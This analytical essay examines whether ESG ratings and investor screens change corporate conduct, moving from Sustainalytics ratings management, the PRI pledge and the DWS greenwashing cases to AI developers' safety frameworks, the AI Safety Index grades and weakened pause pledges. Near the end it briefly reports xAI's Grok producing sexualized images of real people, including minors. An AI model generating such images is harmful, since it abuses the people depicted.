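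Sustainalytics might instead have changed how it scored a criterion when it changed the criterion's weight. Scores did become more volatile when weights rose, as we would expect if the scoring had changed. The researchers reply that a new scoring method should lower some scores as well as raise others, but they found only a tendency for scores to rise. That makes a change in scoring less likely, but scores would also mostly rise if Sustainalytics had started giving credit for more kinds of evidence.

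The scores are evidence against a third possibility, that Sustainalytics was catering to companies by dropping criteria on which they did badly. The average score was 61.5 on criteria it was about to drop and 47.6 on criteria it had just introduced.

The remaining explanation is ratings management, and companies had a good opportunity for it. Sustainalytics sent each company a draft of its report for comment before publishing. Its head of research said that people inside companies "forcefully argue for their point of view" at this stage. The effect was also generally larger at companies with more ESG funds among their shareholders and at companies with more European customers, who tend to care more about these issues. Cornaggia and Cornaggia concede that the pattern among shareholders is "not stark."

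Nobody observed a company writing a policy to please Sustainalytics, so the evidence that companies did this comes from ruling out other explanations. It is still the best explanation for rating changes that were immediate, mostly upward and strongest where paperwork alone can improve a rating. Sustainalytics has since changed its method, but as of 2021 it still asked companies to comment on drafts.

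Companies can also look cleaner by selling their polluting plants, which pollute as much as before under their new owners. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite research by Duchin, Gao and Xu on these sales. An AI developer could similarly look safer by letting a partner release a risky model.

A company's rating sometimes improves without any action by the company. Bloomberg Businessweek examined 155 upgrades by MSCI and concluded that up to half of the companies had been upgraded simply because MSCI changed its method.

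### Ratings follow promises more than results

Ratings management works only if raters reward paperwork, and the main raters seem to. Bams and van der Kroft (2026), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, studied 9,130 listed companies outside the financial industry, in 77 countries, from 2003 to 2022. They divided each company's data into "aspirations", which covers reports, policies, procedures and targets, and "performance", which covers outcomes and controversies, such as actual emissions and injuries. Aspirations also includes some real activity, such as safety training, so the category is broader than promises.

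Ranking companies by dominance combines many indicators without choosing weights. One company outranks another in its industry if it does at least as well on every relevant indicator and better on at least one. A company's score depends on the number of companies it outranks minus the number that outrank it.

Suppose Company A has two accidents and emits 50 tons of carbon, B has four accidents and emits 60 tons, and C has one accident and emits 90 tons. A outranks B because it does better on both measures, but neither can be ranked against C, which has fewer accidents but higher emissions. A therefore scores 1, B scores −1 and C scores 0, and nobody has to decide how many tons of carbon are as bad as an accident.

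They then compared these scores with ESG ratings from four firms. The figures below show how much companies' ratings differed, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of difference in their promises or results.

| Rater | Better promises | Better results |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI | +0.39 | No clear link |
| FTSE | +0.55 | No clear link |
| S&P | +0.55 | −0.03 |
| Sustainalytics | +0.19 | −0.05 |

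Companies with a policy and targets on carbon emissions, for example, had ratings 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale. Actual emissions had no detectable effect on ratings at three of the raters. At S&P, a company that cut its emissions by 1% gained 0.00021 points. At that rate, halving emissions would add about 0.015 points, a tenth of the smallest gain from having the policy and targets.

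Bams and van der Kroft think the ratings identify companies in transition, which make promises first and deliver later, and do not conclude that companies are greenwashing. They also find that investors who have signed a pledge to invest responsibly buy more of a company when its promises improve, but don't respond to its results. When these investors owned more of a transitioning company, it later filed more patents, including on climate technology, and patents are harder to fake than policies.

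The company's cost of equity also fell by about 0.27 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra ownership by these investors. That is roughly 60 times Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate of a screen's effect. The 0.27 figure may be too high, because these investors could be choosing companies whose capital was about to become cheaper anyway. But if even a small part of the effect is real, companies have a strong reason to make promises.

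One of the paper's arguments that companies weren't greenwashing is that they promised more after these investors had bought in, whereas a greenwasher would make promises first to attract them. This isn't very convincing, because the paper's own results show that promises attract these investors. A company that had learned this would promise more both before and after the investors bought in.

Bams and van der Kroft found that companies' better promises went with better results only when the promises were from the latest four years. The link was clearest for subjects that investors were watching closely, such as green investment. There was little follow-through on business ethics and privacy, even though companies promised more on both when more of these investors held shares.

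Ethics and privacy are closer to AI safety than carbon emissions are, because outsiders can't easily measure them, just as they can't see most of what an AI developer tests. Some improvements in ethics or privacy may have gone undetected, since results in these areas depend heavily on which scandals become public. An investor in an AI developer would have the same difficulty, because it would have little evidence to check the company's many promises against.

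### Investors who signed a pledge

Investors also make promises by signing the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), launched in 2006 with United Nations support. Signatories commit to considering ESG issues when they choose and oversee companies. They pay an annual fee and report on their progress each year. By the end of 2021, they managed more than $120 trillion.

*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared 684 signatories with non-signatories, using data up to 2017. It scored each portfolio by averaging three raters' scores for the companies in it, weighted by the size of each holding. Signatories scored slightly higher overall, by 0.06 on a scale where companies' own scores have a standard deviation of about 1. The whole advantage came from signatories outside the United States, whose scores also improved after they signed.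 American signatories scored no better than other American investors and didn't improve after signing.

The researchers also looked at the signatories' own reports. Even American signatories who reported considering ESG issues across all their shares had no better scores than investors who had never signed. Those who reported not considering ESG issues at all had worse scores. This last group tended to have joined recently, had poor returns and served ordinary savers.

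American signatories reported less engagement with companies than signatories elsewhere, and those who did engage had no better scores in later years. This makes it less likely that these investors had low scores because they bought badly rated companies to improve them.

American signatories still received more new money from clients than non-signatories did, and the signatories that did the least about ESG received the most. Signing brought no such benefit outside the United States.

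Kim and Yoon (2023), in *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG*, found much the same among actively managed American mutual funds. Funds that signed attracted a lot of money and often advertised that they had signed, but their ESG scores didn't improve. The study also found no meaningful change, on average, in which shares the funds bought and sold, how they voted or whether they engaged with companies. Only funds that choose shares by computer model improved, and only slightly. Kim and Yoon say a reasonable reader may see greenwashing in these results, but warn that their measures could miss some real effort.

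An earlier draft estimated the extra inflow at 4.3% per quarter for six quarters, according to ThinkAdvisor's *How Committed to ESG Are Asset Managers Really* (2020). At that rate, a $10 billion fund would gain about $2.9 billion. With a hypothetical fee of 0.5%, it would earn more than $14 million extra a year in return for a membership fee and an annual report. In Spence's terms, the pledge resembles the policy document, because careless investors can sign it as easily as careful ones.

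Both studies are weakened by judging portfolios mainly on ESG ratings, which follow companies' promises more closely than their results. A fund that picked companies for their real conduct could look no better than average, and the better scores of investors outside the United States might partly reflect better paperwork at the companies they own. An AI safety screen could have the same fault at two levels if investors promise to favor careful developers and then choose them by what the developers promise.

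### The DWS cases

DWS, a large German asset manager controlled by Deutsche Bank, made ESG promises that were specific enough to check. It called itself a leader in ESG and said ESG was in its "DNA." In 2021 its former chief sustainability officer, Desiree Fixler, said publicly that the company had exaggerated. Police and regulators raided its offices in 2022, and its chief executive, Asoka Wöhrmann, resigned.

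In the American case, DWS's US arm failed to carry out parts of its own written policy on using ESG research in investment decisions from August 2018 until late 2021, according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023). DWS settled for $25 million, including $19 million for its ESG statements, without admitting or denying the findings.

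In April 2025 Frankfurt prosecutors also fined DWS €25 million (about $27 million) for advertising between mid-2020 and January 2023. The trade publication IPE reports that they classed the offense as negligent. DWS accepted the fine and admitted that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant," according to AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025).

The two ESG penalties total about $46 million, or about $10 million for each of the four and a half years the cases cover. A manager charging 0.5% a year could earn that back on $2 billion of extra assets, so the fines alone would be a weak deterrent for a large firm. DWS also lost its chief executive over the scandal, and its share price fell, according to Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025). Other managers may fear those consequences more than the fines.

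The cases were also slow, with almost seven years between the start of the conduct and the last fine. In that time, an AI developer that broke a promise about testing could have replaced the model several times.

### When a cheap promise becomes binding

The DWS case is also the best argument that published promises are worth having, even insincere ones. A company may publish a policy only to please investors and then have to follow it, because employees, journalists and regulators can compare its conduct with what it wrote. A tester who wants six more weeks is in a stronger position if they can cite a written company rule.

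Suppose a policy promises six weeks of tests before every major launch. The careful company would run them anyway, so the policy costs it only the $1 million for drafting. The careless company can save $50 million by launching early. It will keep the promise if

chance of being caught × penalty > saving from breaking it

If breaking the promise carries a 1% chance of a $1 billion penalty, the expected penalty is $10 million. The careless company publishes the policy, collects the $50 million reward and breaks its promise. If the chance is 6%, the expected penalty is $60 million, so the company would rather keep the promise than break it. Publishing would then cost it $51 million, $1 million more than the reward, so it doesn't publish. At 6%, unlike at 1%, investors can tell the two companies apart by whether they publish the policy. With a reward of $55 million, the careless company would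 publish the policy and run the tests.

Promises that take little effort to make can change conduct, but only if they are specific enough to break. Prosecutors did pursue DWS over its claim that ESG was in its DNA, but the SEC's case rested on a policy whose provisions could be checked against what staff did. AI developers' lawyers have good reason to avoid such provisions, since false statements to investors can bring liability.

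Someone also has to notice the breach, which may be why Bams and van der Kroft found the most follow-through on subjects investors were watching. Fixler was a senior insider at DWS, and an outsider reading the firm's brochures could hardly have known what she knew. A developer's testers would know whether they got their six weeks, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements or own shares that would lose value if they spoke up.

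The penalty for breaking a promise must be large compared with what the company saves by breaking it. Fines like those DWS paid would not deter a company from skipping a six-week delay that costs $50 million, even if regulators caught every breach. The company must also be unable to drop the promise just before it becomes inconvenient. If managers can revise a safety framework at any time, it constrains them only to the extent that they fear the reaction to a revision.

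### Which AI criteria are cheapest to meet

The same reasoning can apply to the criteria that investors and raters use for AI developers, many of which closely resemble older criteria in Cornaggia and Cornaggia's data. Nobody has measured what it costs an AI developer to meet them, so the order below, from cheapest to most expensive, is a rough judgment.

| AI criterion | Older ESG counterpart | Cheapest way to meet it | Harder for a careless developer? |
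|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a public pledge | Signing the UN Global Compact | Sign it | No |
| Published safety framework | Formal environmental policy | Write one with vague thresholds | No |
| Board committee on AI risk | Board oversight of ESG issues | Add AI to an existing committee's duties | No |
| Whistleblower policy | Whistleblower program | Set up a hotline | Slightly, since staff have more to report |
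| Executive pay tied to safety | Executive pay tied to ESG | Set an easy target | Only if the target is hard |
| Certified management system | Certified environmental management | Document existing procedures | Somewhat |
| Large safety team | None | Relabel existing staff | Somewhat, if somebody checks what they do |
| Published test results | Reporting on emissions | Publish only the favorable results | Yes, if the rater chooses the tests |
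| Outside evaluator who can publish | External verification of reports | Hire a lenient one and limit its access | Yes, if somebody else chooses it |
| Few serious incidents | Controversies and incidents | Keep incidents quiet | Yes, for incidents that outsiders can see |
| Delaying an unsafe launch | None | Describe an ordinary delay as caution | Usually, since it has more problems to fix |

A careless developer can meet the first three criteria about as easily as a careful one, so giving them more weight would probably produce more documents and little else. They can still be useful as a minimum. Publishing a framework takes little effort, so investors can learn something from a developer's refusal to do it, and a published framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to later.

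The wording of a criterion often matters more than its subject. "Has a safety framework" belongs near the top of the table, but a criterion requiring the company to name the tests it will run, the results that would stop a launch and the person who can stop it would be harder to meet. A careful developer has probably made these decisions already, while a careless one would have to make them or make a false statement. Similarly, a rater could give credit for tying executive pay to safety only if the company has missed the target at least once and paid less as a result.

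Criteria that cost companies more to meet aren't always better. If investors gave credit only for delayed launches, a careful developer whose model passed every test on time would get none, while another could get credit for a delay caused by a chip shortage. When a delay would cost a company far more than any reward investors can offer, investors would do better to look for evidence of its willingness to delay that costs the company less to provide.

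Dated records are one such kind of evidence. A rater could ask for the test logs from a developer's last three launches, including any requests for more time and the replies, and have an outside evaluator check them. A developer that kept such logs could easily hand them over, but one that didn't would have to forge them. The companies in Cornaggia and Cornaggia's study could raise their scores within a month because a new policy counts in full as soon as it is written, but a company can't go back and run last year's tests. Once developers knew that raters would ask for logs, they would all start keeping them, and the careless ones would have to run more tests or record that they had skipped some.

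## What AI companies did while they were being assessed

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has graded AI companies four times since December 2024, which shows how the same companies changed under repeated assessment. The institute doesn't write the Index for investors, so a company's reaction to it would be only indirect evidence about investor screening. But a safety-minded investor would make many of the same requests that the institute does.

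Companies adopted several of the assessor's recommendations. Most of these changes affected what they published, and usually a law, an earlier promise or a scandal also gave them a reason to make the change.

### Grades in four editions

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
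| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |
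| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey replies | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Meta's score doubled over the whole period, and OpenAI's rose by one point in the first year. Anthropic's rose by half a point between the first two editions and has hardly changed since.

Some of this movement comes from changes in the grading. Only four reviewers sat on all four panels. After Summer 2025, the institute also dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, and in 2026 it added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

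A half-point swing in a company's score isn't good evidence that the company changed its conduct. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in Winter 2025 and then halved without a comparable change in the company, which published neither a safety framework nor a whistleblowing policy at any point. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires. Two reviewers had also just joined the panel, and two others left before the next edition.

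Seven of the eight companies in both of the latest editions scored lower in 2026, and the average score fell by 0.16 points. The companies may have become less careful, or the panel may have become stricter. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03 points.

### Which recommendations companies adopted

Companies' responses are easier to trace for specific recommendations than for grades. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed changes that each company could make with "relatively modest effort," and it made further requests that December. The table tracks some of these recommendations through June 2026.

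| Recommendation | Company's response by June 2026 | Other pressure at the time | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: strengthen its draft safety framework (Summer 2025) | Published a full version in August 2025 | New EU duties; a missed deadline of its own | Disclosure |
| Anthropic: publish its whistleblowing policy (Summer 2025) | Published it by February 2026 | New California law | Disclosure |
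| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: publish theirs (Summer 2025) | None published a full policy | Same law | Details given in survey replies |
| Meta: test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results (Summer 2025) | Published a long report on its model Muse Spark | New California law; new AI leadership | Disclosure and testing |
| Meta: complete the Index survey (Winter 2025) | Completed it | None obvious | Disclosure |
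| Z.ai: publish the framework it had promised (Summer 2025) | Not published | Its own promise in Seoul | Nothing |
| OpenAI: do more to prevent psychosis and suicide (Winter 2025) | Added rules for users under 18 | Lawsuits | Safeguards |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind: lobby less against state safety laws (Winter 2025) | Reviewers still found both companies hostile to regulation | None obvious | Nothing |

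The Index's recommendation was at most one of several reasons xAI published its safety framework. The framework came out 34 days after the recommendation of July 17, 2025, but xAI had promised one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, released a draft in early 2025 and missed its own three-month deadline for finishing it. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI also took effect on August 2, 2025, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice.

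xAI's framework also left launch decisions much as they were. It contains numerical thresholds, but the 2026 reviewers found no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release. Under the framework, a model's expected benefits may outweigh a risk identified by a benchmark. A tester who wanted six more weeks could cite the document, but it would not require a manager to agree.

The Index more plausibly influenced Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy. The company told the institute in 2025 that it would publish the policy soon, and it did. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise safety concerns, but that requirement alone doesn't explain why Anthropic made its policy public. OpenAI had already published its own policy after journalists revealed its restrictive non-disparagement terms.

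A company can publish a whistleblowing policy without having a good one. The Future of Life Institute scored Anthropic's policy at 5.7 out of 10 and Google's at 5.6, although Google had shared much of its policy's detail only in the survey. None of the nine companies earned any points for checking whether people who reported concerns later suffered retaliation. Meta scored 4.7, but it obtained an emergency ruling that exposes a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, to a $50,000 fine each time she breaches a non-disparagement agreement. Employees deciding whether to complain about a rushed launch may pay more attention to her case than to the policy.

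### Whether companies tested more

In Summer 2025, three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. By Summer 2026, Meta had clearly joined them, and xAI had published some results. Meta's outside testers for Muse Spark included Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in models, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Meta said these tests finished before employees began using the model widely. OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal use.

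Meta's tests seem to have affected its safeguards. The company judged that Muse Spark, without protections, met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm, added mitigations, and then rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. Outsiders can't tell whether this postponed the launch.

Other kinds of testing didn't spread. In 2026 no company had an independent expert check the quality of its safety evaluations, and none ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the reviewers graded. In Summer 2025, Anthropic was the only company with such a trial.

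Anthropic ran two uplift trials on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, but none on Opus 4.7, its flagship when the institute gathered its evidence. An assessment of one model per company can miss work done a few months earlier. In December 2025, the institute asked xAI to allow more outside testing before its next releases, but the xAI model that reviewers graded in 2026, Grok 4.1, had a model card dated November 2025, so grading it can't show whether xAI took the advice.

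### The weakened pledges to pause

Companies were publishing more, but the 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. These pledges were the most demanding in the companies' frameworks.

Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this commitment with plans that take competitors' behavior into account. Anthropic said it made the change because tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and a company couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued,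 the least careful would set the pace.

A simple condition shows when that last argument works. Let h be the harm per use of the developer's new model, r the harm per use of rival models, and m the fraction of that use that would move to rivals during a pause. If the rest of the use causes no harm, pausing reduces total harm when

h > m × r

Suppose rivals' models cause 2 units of harm per use, and 80% of a new model's use would move to them if its developer paused. Pausing would then reduce harm only if the new model caused more than 1.6 units per use. If the new model were half as harmful as its rivals, pausing would increase harm.

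But a pledge to pause applies only when the developer's own tests suggest that its model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, which is when h is likely to be high. A pause may also drive away few customers, because it delays the new model without withdrawing the old one. The argument is therefore weak for a six-week delay but stronger for a pause of a year or more, during which the developer could lose its technical lead and its influence over how others behave.

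OpenAI's framework has contained a similar condition since April 2025. The company may adjust its requirements in response to a rival's system that has weaker safeguards, but it must say so publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm won't increase. Google DeepMind has argued that safeguards protect society only if other developers adopt them too. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But all three want rivals to stop at the same time, under terms that everyone can verify.

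Anthropic also accepted new duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and plans to commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. These duties produce useful information, and the approval rule could slow a risky decision, but they require less of the company than the old pledge did.

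Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in Winter 2025 to B- in Summer 2026, even though it had weakened a commitment in its framework and one reviewer thought the change had undermined frameworks across the industry. An investor who relied on the grade would have missed the change. The grade also covers how companies identify risks and assign responsibility, and Anthropic's more detailed document may have made up for the weaker commitment.

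Anthropic's private investors don't seem to have resisted the change, since the company raised $30 billion that same month. There is also no public evidence that they asked for it. Soon afterwards, Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models, so it was still willing to lose money to keep some limits.

### The Transparency Index and earlier promises

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, measures only disclosure. It scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their data, computing power, models and effects on users.

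| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, a research collaboration, 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | IBM, 95 |

The jump in 2024 partly reflects a new method. The researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of relying only on what they could find, so companies could earn points by disclosing facts for the first time. They contacted 19 developers and scored the 14 that took part, so the scores left out some secretive companies. For 2025 they revised the indicators substantially and scored several companies that hadn't submitted a report.

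Companies that disclose more under scrutiny can evidently stop doing so. Changes in method probably explain part of the later fall too, but Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two in 2025.

Being publicly traded doesn't seem to have made much difference to companies' scores. Between the first two editions, Amazon, Google and Meta gained 14 points on average, while AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, all private at the time, gained 22.

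In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight voluntary safety commitments from 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study counts only public evidence, so it shows that outsiders can't verify most of these promises, but it doesn't establish that companies broke them.

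The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised to publish a document by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR counted twelve with published frameworks at the end of 2025. Of the nine companies in the 2026 Index, seven had signed, and five of those had published frameworks. The two that hadn't signed had no framework. Signing may have pushed some companies to publish, but companies that already planned to write a framework were also more likely to sign.

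Older industries offer a stricter test of voluntary commitments because regulators can measure their pollution. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that taking part in Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary program, raised a plant's pollution by about 16%. Promises by AI companies may not have the same effect, but the result shows why a rising number of signatures or documents is poor evidence of safer conduct.

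### Tegmark's claim about internal discussions

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. His evidence is that more than half the companies took part in the latest edition, after showing little or no interest at first.

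Participation rose from two of six companies in 2024 to five of eight (63%) in Winter 2025. In 2026, Meta replied for the first time, xAI stopped replying, and Mistral, a new addition, didn't reply, so participation fell to five of nine (56%).

The claim is almost certainly true in a modest sense, because someone at each participating company has to decide how to answer 35 questions. But answering takes little effort and earns credit. With equal weights, a reply adds up to 0.07 points to the overall score, and it can raise marks elsewhere, as Google's did for whistleblowing. Axios quotes Tegmark as saying that participation "shows that they care." It does show that companies care about the Index, but they could answer the questions without changing anything else they do.

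Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is better evidence for his claim than the participation figures are, because the company told the institute about its plan before carrying it out. Stronger evidence would be a dated memo or a former employee's account showing that managers added a test or postponed a release because of a grade, but nobody has published one.

### Other reasons companies changed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. New York and Illinois have passed similar rules, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published new or revised frameworks in March or April 2026. But SB 53 can't be why companies first wrote frameworks,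 because Anthropic and OpenAI had them in 2023, and Meta published its first in February 2025, just before a deadline companies had agreed to in Seoul.

Changes to safeguards at OpenAI and Elon Musk's companies followed public harm much more closely than they followed any rating. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company. On December 18, it added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Winter 2025 Index had called for more work on preventing suicide that month, but OpenAI was already responding to the lawsuit. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people, including minors. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Musk's companies then restricted how it could edit pictures of real people.

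Pressure from employees can change how a company lets others use its technology, but it doesn't always succeed. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In April 2026 about 600 employees asked Google not to deepen its military work, but within days there were reports of a deal to use its Gemini models on classified networks.

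Customers can also push against safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it wanted fewer limits on Anthropic's models. When OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, critics found loopholes in it that could allow mass surveillance, and the company soon added language against domestic surveillance.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks now mention competitors' behavior. Competition can also spread good practice when companies copy each other. The institute tried to use this by asking four companies to match OpenAI's openness about whistleblowing, and one did.

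### What would identify an investor effect

The best test would start with a rating change unrelated to the developer's conduct, such as one caused by a rater's new method. Researchers could then compare what the developer tested, delayed or disclosed before and after the change, and do the same for private developers without such a rating. These developers all face the same rivals and many of the same laws, so a larger change in the rated developer's behavior would suggest that investors had caused it.

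A rougher version is possible with the two latest editions of the Index, using stock market listing in place of a rating change:

| Group | Change in score, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Listed throughout | Meta +0.22, Google DeepMind −0.07, Alibaba Cloud −0.11 | +0.01 |
| Private throughout | Anthropic −0.01, OpenAI −0.03, xAI −0.52, DeepSeek −0.55 | −0.28 |

Listed companies did better by 0.29 points. This comparison leaves out Z.ai, whose score fell by 0.24, because it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, between the two editions.

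The gap is weak evidence because chance alone would produce one at least this large about 17% of the time (in six of the 35 ways to choose three companies out of seven). Even if the three listed companies had all improved more than the other four, chance would produce that result one time in 35.

More companies would help, but the number required is unrealistic. Changes between these two editions had a standard deviation of about 0.26 points. By a common rule of thumb, detecting an effect of size d with 80% power takes about 16 × (0.26 ÷ d)² companies in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.3 points would therefore require 12 listed and 12 private developers. Detecting an effect of 0.06 points, roughly what a published uplift trial would add in the earlier example, would require about 300 of each.

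Private developers are also an imperfect comparison group. Those preparing to list may start trying to please investors early, and a private company may copy a safeguard that investors got a listed rival to adopt. Both would make the effect of investors look smaller than it is. Anthropic's first months as a listed company won't be enough to isolate that effect, because the listing also brought it a huge amount of cash and new disclosure duties.

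Because there are so few companies, dated records of individual requests are probably more useful than averages. The strongest evidence would be a developer adopting a practice soon after an investor asked for it in writing, when no law required it and no recent incident had prompted it. An investor could help create this evidence by publishing the request when making it and asking the developer to record why it agreed.

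### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in 2026, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Converting the grades for each domain into points shows which domains accounted for the changes.

| Domain | Meta | Points | xAI | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D to D+ | +0.3 | D to D- | −0.3 |
| Current harms | D+ to D- | −0.6 | F to F | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | D+ to C- | +0.4 | D+ to D | −0.3 |
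| Existential safety | F to F | 0 | F to F | 0 |
| Governance | D to D+ | +0.3 | D to F | −1.0 |
| Information sharing | D- to D+ | +0.6 | C to D | −1.0 |

Meta gained most in information sharing, where its survey reply counted directly. Its gain in risk assessment is the most likely to matter for safety, because it reflects more testing as well as more disclosure.

Investors probably weren't the main cause of Meta's change in 2026. Meta has been listed since 2012 and Mark Zuckerberg has controlled its votes throughout, so neither explains the change. SB 53 had just come into force, and the Muse Spark report covers much of what the law requires. Reviewers also noticed a different attitude to risk after Meta reorganized its AI leadership. Shareholders could still have played some part through private requests, which rarely become public.

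Meta also kept Muse Spark's weights closed after the institute asked it in December 2025 to be more cautious about releasing them. This was a substantive decision, but the request may not have caused it. Zuckerberg had already said in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it made open, and a closed model is easier to charge for.

About three quarters of xAI's fall came from governance and information sharing. The company stopped answering the survey, and its governance grade fell to F. DeepSeek and Z.ai also fell from D to F on governance, although the institute had found no whistleblowing or retaliation cases at either. Stricter grading may therefore explain part of the drop. xAI's grade for current harms was already an F, so the Grok image scandal couldn't lower it.

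MSCI's rating can't have caused xAI's fall, because the institute stopped gathering evidence on June 3, eight days before MSCI gave SpaceX, xAI's parent, its lowest grade. xAI didn't reply to the survey, which went out in April while SpaceX was preparing to sell shares. A company that expected investors to care about a safety grade would have had most reason to reply then. Lawyers often tell companies to say little outside the prospectus before an offering, so xAI's silence doesn't prove indifference. But OpenAI, which filed its own preliminary paperwork that June, did reply.
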